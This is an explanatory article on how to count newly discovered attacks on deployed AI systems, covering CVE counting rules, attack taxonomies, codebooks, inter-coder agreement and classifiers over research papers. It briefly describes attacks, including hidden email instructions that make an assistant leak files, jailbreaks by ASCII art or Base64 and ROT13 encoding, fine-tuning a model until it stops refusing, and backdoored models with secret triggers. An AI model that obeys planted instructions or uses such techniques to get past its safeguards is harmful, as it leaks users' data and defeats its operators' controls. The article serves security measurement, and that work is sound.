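# Measuring how many new attacks on deployed AI systems are discovered each year

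## What is counted, and where the counts come from

Measuring how many new attacks on deployed AI systems are discovered each year requires deciding what counts as one attack, collecting reports of attacks and comparing the yearly totals. A deployed AI system is a product or service in real use that contains a machine learning model (a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's rules), together with the software that runs the model. Nobody keeps a complete register of attacks on such systems. Many published figures come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that gives each accepted software flaw an identifier, but they vary widely. For 2024, *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (Jordan, 2025), written for the security company Fluency, gives 4 AI-related records, Wallarm's *Annual 2025 API ThreatStats™ Report* (2025) gives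 439, and *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues), written for Trend Micro's TrendAI, gives 1,583.

### Attack, vulnerability and incident

Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI assistant that can read their email and search the firm's files. An outsider sends one employee a message containing a hidden instruction to find the latest contract and send its contents to a web address. Later, the employee asks the assistant to summarise the inbox. As Jordan points out, a language model takes in its whole input as one string of text. The outsider's instruction therefore arrives alongside the employee's request, and the model may carry out both. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user.

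An attack is a method of making an AI system break a security or safety property that its operator relies on, such as keeping contracts inside the firm. The method exists as soon as someone works it out, even if nobody ever tries it on a real company. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product that an attack can use. The assistant in this story might have one because its software opens any web address the model outputs, while a rival product that blocks outside addresses can read the same email and leak nothing. An incident is an event in which someone attacks a system in use or the system causes harm. If the outsider sends the email in March and the contract leaks, that is one incident.

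The totals for new attacks, vulnerabilities and incidents can change independently. One new attack that works on five assistants may produce five vulnerabilities and no incidents. Because criminals reuse old methods, a year with many incidents may contain no new attacks. CVE-2025-32711, which Jordan lists as command or prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real record from the same family as the email example. It documents a vulnerability, but on its own it doesn't show how many firms lost data.

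Publishers do not always use the words this way. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) come close, defining a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Incident" is used more loosely. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, as covering any alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system. That includes cases with no attacker, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, so anyone counting attacks has to separate them from the other reports first.

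Attacks on machine learning also fit the idea of a "flaw in a product" less well than ordinary hacking does. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy centre, lists the main kinds: altering an input so that the model errs, tampering with the model or its training data, stealing either, and exploiting bugs in the surrounding software. Only the bugs behave like normal software flaws. CSET found that patches for the other kinds often fix the problem only partly, and that many systems may be inherently vulnerable. The vendor of the email assistant can block outside web addresses and announce a fix, but the model may still obey the next hidden instruction. Anyone counting vulnerabilities needs a rule for deciding whether that instruction exploits a new one or the old one.

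### Three meanings of "AI vulnerability"

Headline writers use the same phrase for flaws in AI systems, flaws that AI tools find in other software, and flaws in code that AI tools wrote. Only flaws in AI systems belong in a count of attacks on them.

Flaws found by AI are by far the largest group in the news of 2026. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes most of that year's surge in CVE records to automated discovery. The total does not show what kind of software is affected, and nearly all of it could be browsers, printers or accounting packages. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies may assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover, provided a human validates each finding. The CVE rules keep credits out of a record's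 prose description but allow them in a separate field, so a keyword count that searches whole records for an AI model's name can include a flaw that the model found in a PDF reader.

The main tracker for code written by AI is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*. It scanned 46,831 security advisories and, between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, listed 78 flaws that AI-generated code had introduced. The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). One of the listed flaws, which could give a stranger administrator rights in an application called MyTube, is an ordinary login failure in code written with a coding assistant.

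The groups overlap. Several of the Georgia Tech entries concern OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and the tracker links the faulty code to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. These flaws are both in an AI system and in AI-written code, and they would belong to all three groups if an AI tool had also found them. Anyone counting should therefore check only whether the affected product is an AI system, regardless of who wrote the code or found the flaw.

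AI-related flaws fall into two groups. Some allow an AI-specific attack, which works through the model's learned behaviour, its training data or its instructions. Others are AI infrastructure flaws, which are ordinary software mistakes in products used to build or run AI, such as a graphics-chip driver or the server that hosts a model. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and found that roughly 1.57% were relevant to AI. About 1.05% (around 1,340 records) were conventional flaws in AI supply chains, and 0.52% (around 670) involved attacks on the AI itself. These shares depend on the classifier's judgement, but they match the experience of the CVE programme's AI working group, which reported that most issues arise in applications of AI models and few in the models themselves (CVE Board minutes, 2025). Much of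 the difference between the counts of 4 and 1,583 comes from whether the publisher includes infrastructure flaws.

### How a flaw becomes a CVE record

The CVE Program dates from 1999. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the program and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA is its only sponsor. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the identifiers, each within an agreed scope. Many are software vendors covering their own products. There were 24 CNAs in 2016, according to the CVE Program, and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA now puts the number at 510. When more organisations can file records, more records are filed, even if software gets no worse.

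When a researcher discovers the weakness in the email assistant, the CNA with the best-fitting scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier under the rules in force since August 2026. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must judge whether the flaw is real and, if it is, direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the vendor is not a CNA, MITRE prefers that the vendor request an identifier from MITRE's own "CNA of last resort", but the researcher can apply directly if the vendor is unwilling or unreachable. No CNA may reject a case solely because the technology is AI.

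The rules also call for a separate identifier for each flaw that can be fixed independently, so one discovery can produce several. If five email assistants share the same faulty component, they share one identifier, but if each vendor made the same mistake in its own code, the CNAs should assign five. The number of CVE records therefore depends partly on how vendors share software.

A CVE identifier is first reserved. It becomes published when the CNA releases the record, or rejected if it turns out to be a duplicate or not a flaw. The CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* covers these states. A CNA that discloses a flaw must publish the record within 72 hours. The year in an identifier can be the year of disclosure, publication or reservation, so a record that begins "CVE-2024" may have been published in 2025. Totals for 2024 can therefore differ depending on whether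 records are counted by the year in the identifier or by publication date.

Some flaws never enter this process. Under the rules, a CNA may not assign an identifier to a vulnerability that neither it nor anyone else intends to make public, and a vendor that runs its assistant entirely on its own servers can fix a flaw without telling anyone. CNAs also differ in how readily they assign identifiers. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the Linux project became a CNA in February 2024 and then began assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes carried back into older versions. New versions of the rules arrived in May 2024, May 2025 and August 2026, and none of them apply to records already published, so a series that spans those dates combines records made under different rules.

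After a CVE record is published, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), enriches it with details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. People often confuse the NVD with the CVE list, and Jordan's article wrongly says that NIST runs the CVE list. NIST used to aim to enrich every record, but in April 2026 it announced that it would enrich only those that meet certain criteria and leave the rest as "lowest priority" (NIST, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities come first. A search that uses the NVD's product lists to find AI products will probably miss more records after the change, and could show a fall in AI flaws that never happened.

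Records should also carry a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of flaw types. CWE-94, for instance, means code injection, where an attacker can trick a program into running their commands. The labels can show which kinds of flaw are common, but many records lack them. Girnus and colleagues found CWE data for only 664 of the 6,086 AI-related records they collected from 2018 to 2025. The most frequent label among those 664 was cross-site scripting, a decades-old web flaw.

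Open-source projects often announce flaws first in security advisories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code. Each advisory has an identifier that starts with "GHSA". GitHub can also assign CVE identifiers, and many advisories have a matching CVE record, but some do not. The Georgia Tech tracker describes its 78 cases as CVEs, yet at least one of them, a memory-exhaustion flaw in a PDF tool called PDFME, is listed there with only a GHSA identifier. Merging advisories and CVE records without checking for pairs would count many flaws twice, and using only CVE records would miss flaws that have only an advisory.

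### Five kinds of source

Vulnerability records cover one stretch of an attack's life. Four other kinds of source pick it up earlier or later.

| Source | What one entry describes | When it picks up the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | A method, often tried on a model in a laboratory | Early, sometimes before any product is at risk |
| Vendor and bounty reports | A finding in a product, or activity a vendor sees among its customers | During private reporting and repair, or once attackers are active |
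| Vulnerability records | A flaw in a named product | At public disclosure |
| Underground forums | A method or tool that criminals discuss or sell | When attackers take it up, before or after defenders learn of it |
| Curated catalogues | A technique, flaw or incident that editors have accepted | Usually last, after someone else has reported it |

The buried-email trick might appear in all five, or only one. An academic team could publish it without any criminal ever using it, or a seller on a forum could offer a working version months before any researcher writes it up. Papers cover the most ideas but are the furthest from deployed systems. CSET, writing before assistants of this sort were common, judged that attacks on machine learning tended to be brittle and often failed outside the laboratory.

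Bounty programmes pay researchers to report flaws, so their counts depend on where rewards are offered. Girnus and colleagues report that Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative received 35 AI-related submissions, 15 of them about products from the chip maker Nvidia. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added its first category for AI infrastructure. Girnus and colleagues expect this to lead to more findings in such products, as earlier new categories did. Such a rise would reflect search effort at least as much as danger.

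Krawczyk and colleagues distinguish catalogues of vulnerabilities, such as the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), from catalogues of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, and catalogues of attackers' behaviour. The best-known of the last kind, MITRE ATLAS, describes techniques used against AI systems. Of the three, ATLAS comes closest to listing attacks themselves, so its entries are poorly suited to being counted together with CVE records, which describe vulnerabilities.

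### Who uses the counts

At a forum on AI-enabled discovery in July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) asked participants about their work. The largest group, 31%, mainly evaluated reports, assigned identifiers or coordinated disclosure. Another 17% managed vulnerabilities inside an organisation, and 17% worked on policy, governance, risk or research.

A yearly total is almost useless to people deciding what to patch, because they need to know which flaws affect their own systems and which ones attackers are using. "Not all vulnerabilities matter," Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said at the DEF CON hacking conference, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security similarly argued at the CVE forum that exploitation and repair are better measures of risk than the number of records.

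The raw total is the right number for planning capacity, because every record takes time to process, whether or not the flaw it describes is dangerous. NIST changed its enrichment policy after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up.

Standards bodies need to know what kinds of flaws are appearing so that they can write rules for them. The CVE working group on AI has drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get an identifier, and if CNAs adopt it, later counts will change. Companies that build assistants need to know which attack methods are new so that they can test against them, and they can learn little about that from a list of affected products.

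Vendors also use the figures to sell their products. Wallarm, which sells protection for APIs (the interfaces programs use to communicate), reported that 98.9% of the AI vulnerabilities it counted were related to APIs. Jordan argues that Wallarm's definition reflects its marketing more than the state of AI security. The complaint is fair, but Fluency and Trend Micro sell security products too, so all three totals for 2024 come from publishers with a commercial interest in the subject.

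## Deciding what counts as one new attack

Anyone publishing a yearly total has to decide which systems count as deployed, which classes of attack to include, what counts as one attack, what makes a case new, and which date places it in a year. They should write down all five decisions before the first case arrives, because a publisher who decides later can unintentionally choose the answers that give the steepest rise.

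### Which systems count as deployed

Under the strictest rule, an attack counts only if someone has run it against a live product while customers were using it. This rule fits the question well, but it excludes attacks by researchers who work on copies to avoid harming real users. Under the loosest rule, any attack on any released model counts. Coders can apply this rule quickly, but the resulting count mostly measures how many experiments people run on downloadable models.

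Many cases fall in between. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes researchers who trained their own model to imitate Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to get past the real one. This attack belongs in the count because it worked on a deployed system, even though no criminal took part. A team that attacks only a downloadable model, and argues that the attack should carry over to commercial chatbots, provides weaker evidence. Attacks do sometimes transfer, so the case is worth keeping on a waiting list until someone tries the attack on a named product. The evidence grades in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques can help with borderline cases.

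The CVE Program tells CNAs not to assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A count built only on CVE records will therefore miss attacks on deployed AI systems such as a bank's in-house fraud detector, even if it screens millions of payments. The program also forbids identifiers for flaws planted deliberately for teaching, an exclusion worth copying. Its guidance for the pilot with AI companies asks participants not to assign an identifier if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world security relevance.

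A workable rule is to count a product if customers or staff could use it on the day of the test and the test ran on the product itself or on the same released version in a supported configuration.

### Which attacks to include

Vassilev and colleagues provide a ready-made list of attack classes. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a working model misclassifies it. Researchers found 100 such inputs among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which took no advanced mathematics. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with a model's training data. Attackers once sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let their later messages through.

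A privacy attack extracts information about the model or its data. For example, someone might learn that a person's record was in the training data for a study of a rare disease, which by itself suggests a diagnosis. Misuse means getting around restrictions on what a model will produce, as when a user draws a forbidden word in ASCII art (a picture made of typed characters) and the chatbot answers a question it would otherwise refuse. In a supply chain attack, someone publishes a ready-made model with a secret trigger, which can survive even if a company that adopts the model trains it further.

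A prompt injection is direct if the attacker is the system's user, and indirect if the attacker plants text in something the system will read, such as an email with instructions for an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

These labels mix attackers' goals, such as misuse and privacy, with their methods, such as evasion and prompt injection, which complicates counting. The NIST index in Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by goal, so direct prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The index has 36 lines but only 23 distinct attack IDs. Two more IDs, for indirect injections that make a system unusable or slow, appear in the text but not in the index. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the page where the index begins, so coders should record which version they used.

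Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, present a simpler scheme from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which sorts attacks into eleven types by technical mechanism alone. Six of NIST's IDs become one type, prompt injection, and five become another, data poisoning. The scheme is finer than NIST's in a few places. For example, it divides NIST's single ID for reconstructing training data among three subtypes.

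Kiribuchi and colleagues also add two types that they find missing from NIST's taxonomy. One is code injection, in which an attacker distributes a model file that contains malicious code. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to other taxonomies, and a count limited to AI-specific attacks would probably do the same. The other is adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone with access to a model's training functions retrains it until it stops refusing. Kiribuchi and colleagues overstate this gap, because the NIST taxonomy names "fine-tuning circumvention" without giving it an ID. They also treat Rowhammer, which tampers with a computer's physical memory, as a separate type. They match it to NIST's model extraction, although they list malfunctioning models as well as stolen ones among its effects.

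The Japanese scheme is the better basis for a yearly total because each attack has one place in it. Coders can still note the NIST ID beside each case so that their totals can be compared with other people's. They should be careful with shared labels, though, because "AI supply chain" in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* covers conventional software flaws, whereas NIST uses "supply chain" for attacks such as poisoned models.

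Jailbreaks are the hardest attacks to classify. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to bypass restrictions on a model's output. Kiribuchi and colleagues count jailbreaks as prompt injection, arguing that the two terms often refer to the same attack and that "jailbreak" names only the result. According to the mapping notes in the CWE entry on badly neutralised prompts, jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection may need a different label.

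Whether to count jailbreaks at all is also debatable. The developer trained the model to refuse and the operator relies on the refusal, so a jailbreak meets the definition of an attack. But the person typing is usually the customer, and the attack may not affect anyone else's data or account. Jailbreaks can also be generated almost without limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated set-ups in which one model writes jailbreaks, another responds and a third judges the result, so counting individual prompts would measure how long such a system ran. The safest course is to count jailbreak techniques in a separate subtotal, which readers can include or leave out.

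The count excludes harmful output that no attacker caused, but such cases can be hard to recognise. A chatbot may answer a patient's honest question with the wrong dose by mistake, or because someone planted text in a web page to cause the error. A screenshot of the answer seldom shows which happened, so coders need a description of the steps that led to it.

### What adds one to the total

Counting techniques comes closest to measuring how many new attacks people discover, but it takes the most judgement. Counting affected products is more useful to buyers assessing their exposure. Counting findings, where each finding is one demonstration on one product, suits bounty programmes, which have to check every report. Records have public identifiers and are easy to count. Papers are easy to search for, but one paper may contain several attacks or no new ones.

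The choice of what to count matters more for AI than for ordinary software. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks on AI generally do not depend on a particular model. An evasion method that fools one image classifier may fool many others, so a count of affected products can rise simply because a team tested more of them.

A database built for AI vulnerabilities can count attacks differently from the CVE list. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes such a database. Its example entry gives one identifier to an attack on machine learning services from both Google and Amazon. Under the CVE rules, the attack should receive two identifiers if the services do not share the vulnerable code.

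### How flaws become one record or many

The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older guide, reduced the test of independent fixing to whether someone could write a code fix for one bug alone. Bugs that pass this test still count separately if the vendor later fixes them in one update. A common sign that flaws are separate is that they affect different versions of the product. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed this test to replace counting by type of vulnerability, so a series that goes back that far may mix two units.

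Under the current rules, CNAs count conditions that depend on each other together. For example, if a program writes past the end of its memory only when a number grows too large for its storage, the two errors count as one vulnerability. CNAs also don't count a separate vulnerability for a product when its maker updates a faulty library.

Uncertainty can lower or raise the count. A CNA should assign one identifier when it cannot tell whether two issues can be fixed independently, but separate identifiers when it cannot tell whether two products share the vulnerable code. A single discovery can therefore generate more records when less is known about what closed AI products have in common.

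The rule on shared functions could have the largest effect on AI assistants. Suppose ten assistants use the same language model and all ten obey instructions planted in an email. If there is a secure way to use the model, the CVE Program requires a separate identifier for each assistant known to be vulnerable. If there is no secure way, all ten share one identifier. If the CNA is unsure, it should assign ten. Vassilev and colleagues report that current defences do not fully protect against prompt injection, but that designers can limit the damage, for instance by giving fewer permissions to the model that reads untrusted text. A CNA could therefore justify assigning either one identifier or ten to the same attack.

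The number can also change after publication. CNAs may merge identifiers and reject the redundant ones, or split one identifier into several. If a repair leaves part of the problem in place, the CNA may assign a new identifier or keep using the old one. Some changes correct counting mistakes. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* lists common causes of these mistakes, including two CNAs assigning identifiers to the same flaw without talking to each other. Anyone counting records should therefore save a dated copy of the data so that later readers can reproduce the total.

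### When an attack is new

A count could include only new classes of attack. This suits standards bodies, which have to revise their taxonomies when a new class appears, but the count would be zero or close to it in most years. At the other extreme, an attack could count as new each time someone shows it on another product. That rule is easy to apply, but a known attack could then add to the total with every product launch.

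Counting new techniques avoids both problems, provided that coders agree on how different two techniques must be to count separately. Among hand-written jailbreaks, Vassilev and colleagues put Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, under "special encoding" and ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, under "character transformation". Both disguise a request so that it no longer resembles what the model learned to refuse. Coders would therefore count two techniques if they used the finest categories, but only one if they grouped techniques by underlying principle.

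The CVE Program's test would count an attack as new if the defence against the old one did not stop it. This test works badly for AI because the defences are so weak. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that defeated 13 published defences by adapting attacks to them, and another that bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples. Under the CVE test, each of those adaptations could count as a new attack.

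Comparing mechanisms is more stable. Coders can record what the attacker controls, how the attack misleads the model, and which function of the system turns the error into harm. Two cases that match on all three count as the same attack, so encoding a request in Base64 and encoding it in ROT13 count once. An old trick can count as a new attack if the system around the model changes. For example, planted text that could once only spoil a summary may be able to leak files after the vendor lets the assistant send email. The CVE Program accepts a similar idea for ordinary software, where faster computers can turn an old encryption method into a new vulnerability.

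Names are an unreliable way to tell whether an attack is new. Researchers working on genetic data described "tracing attacks" that machine learning researchers now call membership inference. Two groups can also discover the same technique independently, as happened in 2013 with an effective way of computing adversarial examples. A count of techniques should include each of these once.

Before the first counted year, coders should also list the techniques already described in the older literature. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion attacks back to 1988, followed by attacks on spam filters in 2004. A project that began in 2020 with an empty list would record evasion, a 32-year-old idea, as a new discovery.

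### Which date to use

The date of discovery fits the question best, but researchers often leave it out and outsiders cannot check it. Vendors and bounty programmes may log when someone reported an attack, though those logs are mostly private. The year in a CVE identifier is free and easy to extract, but its meaning varies from record to record, and CNAs may not change a published identifier just to correct the year.

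The date of first publication is the best choice for a total that combines several kinds of source, because two coders reading the same document should find the same date. Coders can note the discovery and report dates separately where a source gives them. Fazelnia and colleagues' list of fifteen fields has a single "report date" for when someone first identified or reported the vulnerability, which is worth avoiding because those events can be months apart.

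When attacks are counted by publication date, a change in the delay before publication can look like growth. Suppose researchers find ten attacks every month and always publish three months later. Each year's total is 120. If they eliminate the delay over the course of one year, that year's total includes 15 months of discoveries, or 150 attacks. The count rises by 25% even though the rate of discovery did not change.

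### One invented case under seven counting units

In this invented case, three vendors, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell office assistants. Researchers find that planted text can make each assistant copy a confidential figure into the title of a meeting invitation and send the invitation to an outsider. The text can arrive in an email or a shared document, and both routes work on all three assistants. Indirect prompt injection is already well known, but nobody has described this use of meeting invitations.

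Alder and Birch use the same open-source calendar component, while Cedar wrote its own. In each codebase, asking the user to confirm outside invitations blocks both routes. The researchers publish one paper, and the CNAs publish two CVE records, one for the shared component and one for Cedar's code.

| Counting unit | Adds to the total | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New attack class | 0 | Indirect prompt injection already exists as a class |
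| New technique | 1 | Both routes rely on the same mechanism |
| Paper | 1 | The researchers describe everything in one publication |
| CVE record | 2 | There are two separate codebases to fix |
| Route | 2 | Text can arrive by email or shared document |
| Affected product | 3 | All three assistants are vulnerable |
| Finding | 6 | Two routes work on each of three products |

The number of records depends on details that have little to do with the attack. There should be three records if the CNA could not establish that Alder and Birch share code, and four if each route needed its own repair in each codebase.

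The dating rule can move the case to another year. Suppose the researchers made the discovery in November 2025, the CNAs reserved both identifiers in December, and the paper and records came out in February 2026. The case belongs to 2026 by publication date but to 2025 by discovery date, and the two records may also have 2025 in their identifiers.

### A codebook entry and a test of agreement

A codebook gives coders written instructions for classifying cases. The entry below is for a yearly count of new techniques. Some of the fields that Fazelnia and colleagues propose, such as vendor, affected products and references, would be useful in each case file, but their list has no field for comparing a case with earlier attacks.

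| Item | Instruction to coders |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Find a public document that describes the steps of the attack and names at least one product it worked on. |
| Deployed | Answer yes if customers or staff could use the product on the test date, and the test ran on the product or on the same released version in a supported configuration. |
| Included | Accept attacks that work through training data, instructions or learned behaviour. Reject ordinary software flaws and harmful output without an attacker. Mark jailbreaks "J" and total them separately. |
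| Unit | Count one technique for each combination of (a) what the attacker controls: training data, the model, content the system reads, or the attacker's own input; (b) how the attack misleads the model; and (c) the system function that turns this into harm. |
| New | Answer yes if neither the starting list nor any document with an earlier public date describes the same combination. Ignore changes of wording, language, encoding, file type, model version or product. |
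| Date | Use the day on which the earliest qualifying document became public. |
| Doubt | If the document does not settle an answer, write "unclear". Leave the case out of the main total and publish the number of unclear cases. |

In the invented case, the attacker controls content that the system reads, the model follows instructions planted in it, and the invitation function sends the data out. Both coders should record one new technique, dated February 2026. The instruction for doubtful cases differs from the CVE Program's, which tells CNAs to lean towards assigning an identifier when they cannot decide. The CVE Program's rule suits a list meant to help people discuss possible flaws, but it would inflate a yearly total.

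To find out whether the instructions are precise enough, two people should code the same sample separately and compare their answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

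Suppose two coders judge 100 reports. Both call 20 of them new and 60 not new, and each calls 10 new that the other rejects. Observed agreement is 80%. Since each coder calls 30% of the reports new, they would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.6 are substantial and values above 0.8 are almost perfect, though these cut-offs are arbitrary. Each coder would report 30 new attacks, so comparing their totals would not reveal that they agree on only 20.

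Kappa is most useful when new attacks are rare. If two coders each call 5 of 100 reports new but have only one of those in common, they still agree on 92% of the reports, but kappa is only about 0.16. Coders should calculate kappa before they discuss their answers, and separately for "deployed", "included" and "new", so that a low figure shows which instruction needs rewriting. They should then test the new wording on reports that neither has seen.

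## Counting attacks in academic papers

To count attacks in academic papers, researchers choose a set of papers, search it for work on AI security, sort the results by type, remove defences and surveys, and keep the attacks demonstrated on a deployed system. Several of the best-known figures come from only the first two steps. They are counts of papers about AI security, and only a small part of those papers describe new attacks on products in use.

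### From a corpus to a count

The number of attack papers counted depends on which publications are searched. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 review papers and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers after removing duplicates. Attacks made up 68% of the classified papers from security venues and 53% of those from AI venues. But the AI venues published more attack papers (332, against 189), so a search limited to security conferences would miss most of them. Review papers also undercount recent work because they take time to write and publish, which is probably why Zhang's yearly counts fall after 2022.

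Searching arXiv, a free site where researchers often post papers before formal publication, avoids most of this delay. But some attacks first appear elsewhere. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), for example, cites Simon Willison's September 2022 blog post for prompt injection against the language model GPT-3. A count limited to arXiv would date such an attack by a later paper.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched nearly everything posted to arXiv in ten years for defences against adversarial examples, the altered inputs that fool a model in an evasion attack. A search for attacks could follow most of the same steps.

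| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Collect the papers | 612,495 |
| Use a simple text classifier to find papers on attacking and defending machine learning | Just over 10,000 |
| Ask the language model GPT-4o to pick out possible defences | 1,652 |
| Keep papers with public code, read them, and drop near-duplicates | 211 |
| Keep papers whose code still runs | 46 |

Carlini and colleagues let many irrelevant papers through GPT-4o's filter to miss few defences. Their last step, running the papers' code, would be wrong for an attack count. Most of the code failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and an attack may have worked on a live product even if nobody can run its code today. The people classifying papers should instead check whether each attack was tested on a deployed system.

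Sorting papers by type can also distort the count. Zhang labels a paper an attack if its main contribution is to identify, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting vulnerabilities. Surveys, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and papers with no dominant contribution are labelled "other". This rule suits Zhang's comparison of attack and defence research, but a count of new attacks based on it would include papers that only re-test old attacks and exclude a benchmark paper that introduces a new one. Coders should therefore include a paper if it introduces a new attack, even if it is mainly a defence, benchmark or survey, and exclude it otherwise.

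### Carlini's list and its continuation

The longest-running count of this literature is a list of adversarial example papers that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept. He included any paper that was mainly about adversarial examples or used them extensively. He counted defences as well as attacks and did not screen for quality or novelty. Carlini (2018), a reading guide last updated in November 2019, calls the list "unfiltered" and puts it at more than 1,000 papers.

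Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* reports a broader early count by the research firm Adversa, which found more than 1,500 AI security papers posted to arXiv in 2019, up from 56 in 2016. Adversa's figure for 2019 alone exceeds Carlini's round number for all years, mainly because "AI security" covers much more than adversarial examples.

Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A research group in Japan then took over, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The group trained a text classifier on Carlini's entries and runs it on new arXiv papers every week. The classifier uses TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a paper and less weight the more common it is across all papers. Logistic regression then combines the weights into a score between 0 and 100%. Waseda University lists every paper that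 scores at least 40%, which came to 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026.

The count of 2,806 papers is not directly comparable with counts from earlier years of Carlini's list, because the selection method changed in September 2025. A rise or fall across that date could be due to the classifier.

### What the AUC and the cut-off mean

Waseda reports that its classifier has an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.998 on papers kept out of the training data. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen relevant paper higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Waseda's classifier therefore ranks 998 of every 1,000 such pairs correctly, compared with 500 for random guessing.

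Even with an AUC that high, many papers on the list can be irrelevant, because relevant papers are rare. Suppose researchers post 20,000 papers in a month and 200 of them are about adversarial examples. A classifier that catches 90% of the relevant papers and includes 0.5% of the rest would list 180 relevant papers and 99 irrelevant ones. More than a third of the list would be irrelevant, yet these error rates are compatible with an AUC of 0.998.

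The AUC also does not depend on where the group sets the cut-off, but the total does. The August 2026 list has 226 papers. It would have 171 with a cut-off of 50%, 77 with 80%, and 40 with 90%. No single cut-off is correct, because a low one suits a first search if someone reads the results, while a high one suits a reader who wants a short list and can accept missing some papers.

### One month of the list

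The score measures how closely a paper's wording resembles that of the papers Carlini listed, so it cannot separate attacks from other work. KAN-Robust-Bench, a benchmark of how well one type of neural network withstands attacks, scores 99%, near the top of the August 2026 list. "Double Down on Defense", a defence for image-matching software, scores 98%, and a survey of attacks that slow down vision models scores 91%. "Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems", which is about attacks on software that reads text in images, scores 94%, lower than the benchmark and the defence.

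Papers from other fields appear lower on the list. One analyses measurements of Spectre, a family of attacks on computer processors (46%). Another trains image generators with an "adversarial" loss, a technical term unrelated to attackers (41%). A paper on the General Lotto game, a mathematical model of how opponents divide their resources, scores 40%, just enough to make the list. Raising the cut-off to 50% would still leave in a study of whether adversarial self-play improves legal reasoning, which scores 52%.

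The 2,806 papers are therefore a pool to search for attacks. The figure is not a yearly total of attacks, because some of the papers describe defences and others are unrelated to AI security.

### Estimating the total from a sample

Coders can estimate how many of the 2,806 papers describe new attacks on deployed systems by reading a random sample. In a hypothetical example, two coders apply the codebook to 300 randomly drawn papers and agree that 24 qualify. That is 8% of the sample, and 8% of 2,806 is about 224 papers.

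Another random sample would probably give a slightly different share. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this uncertainty, uses the share p, the sample size n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If coders repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. In this example the interval is 5.4% to 11.6%, or about 152 to 326 papers. The list covers 351 days, so scaling up to 365 days gives an estimate of 233 papers a year, with an interval of 159 to 339.

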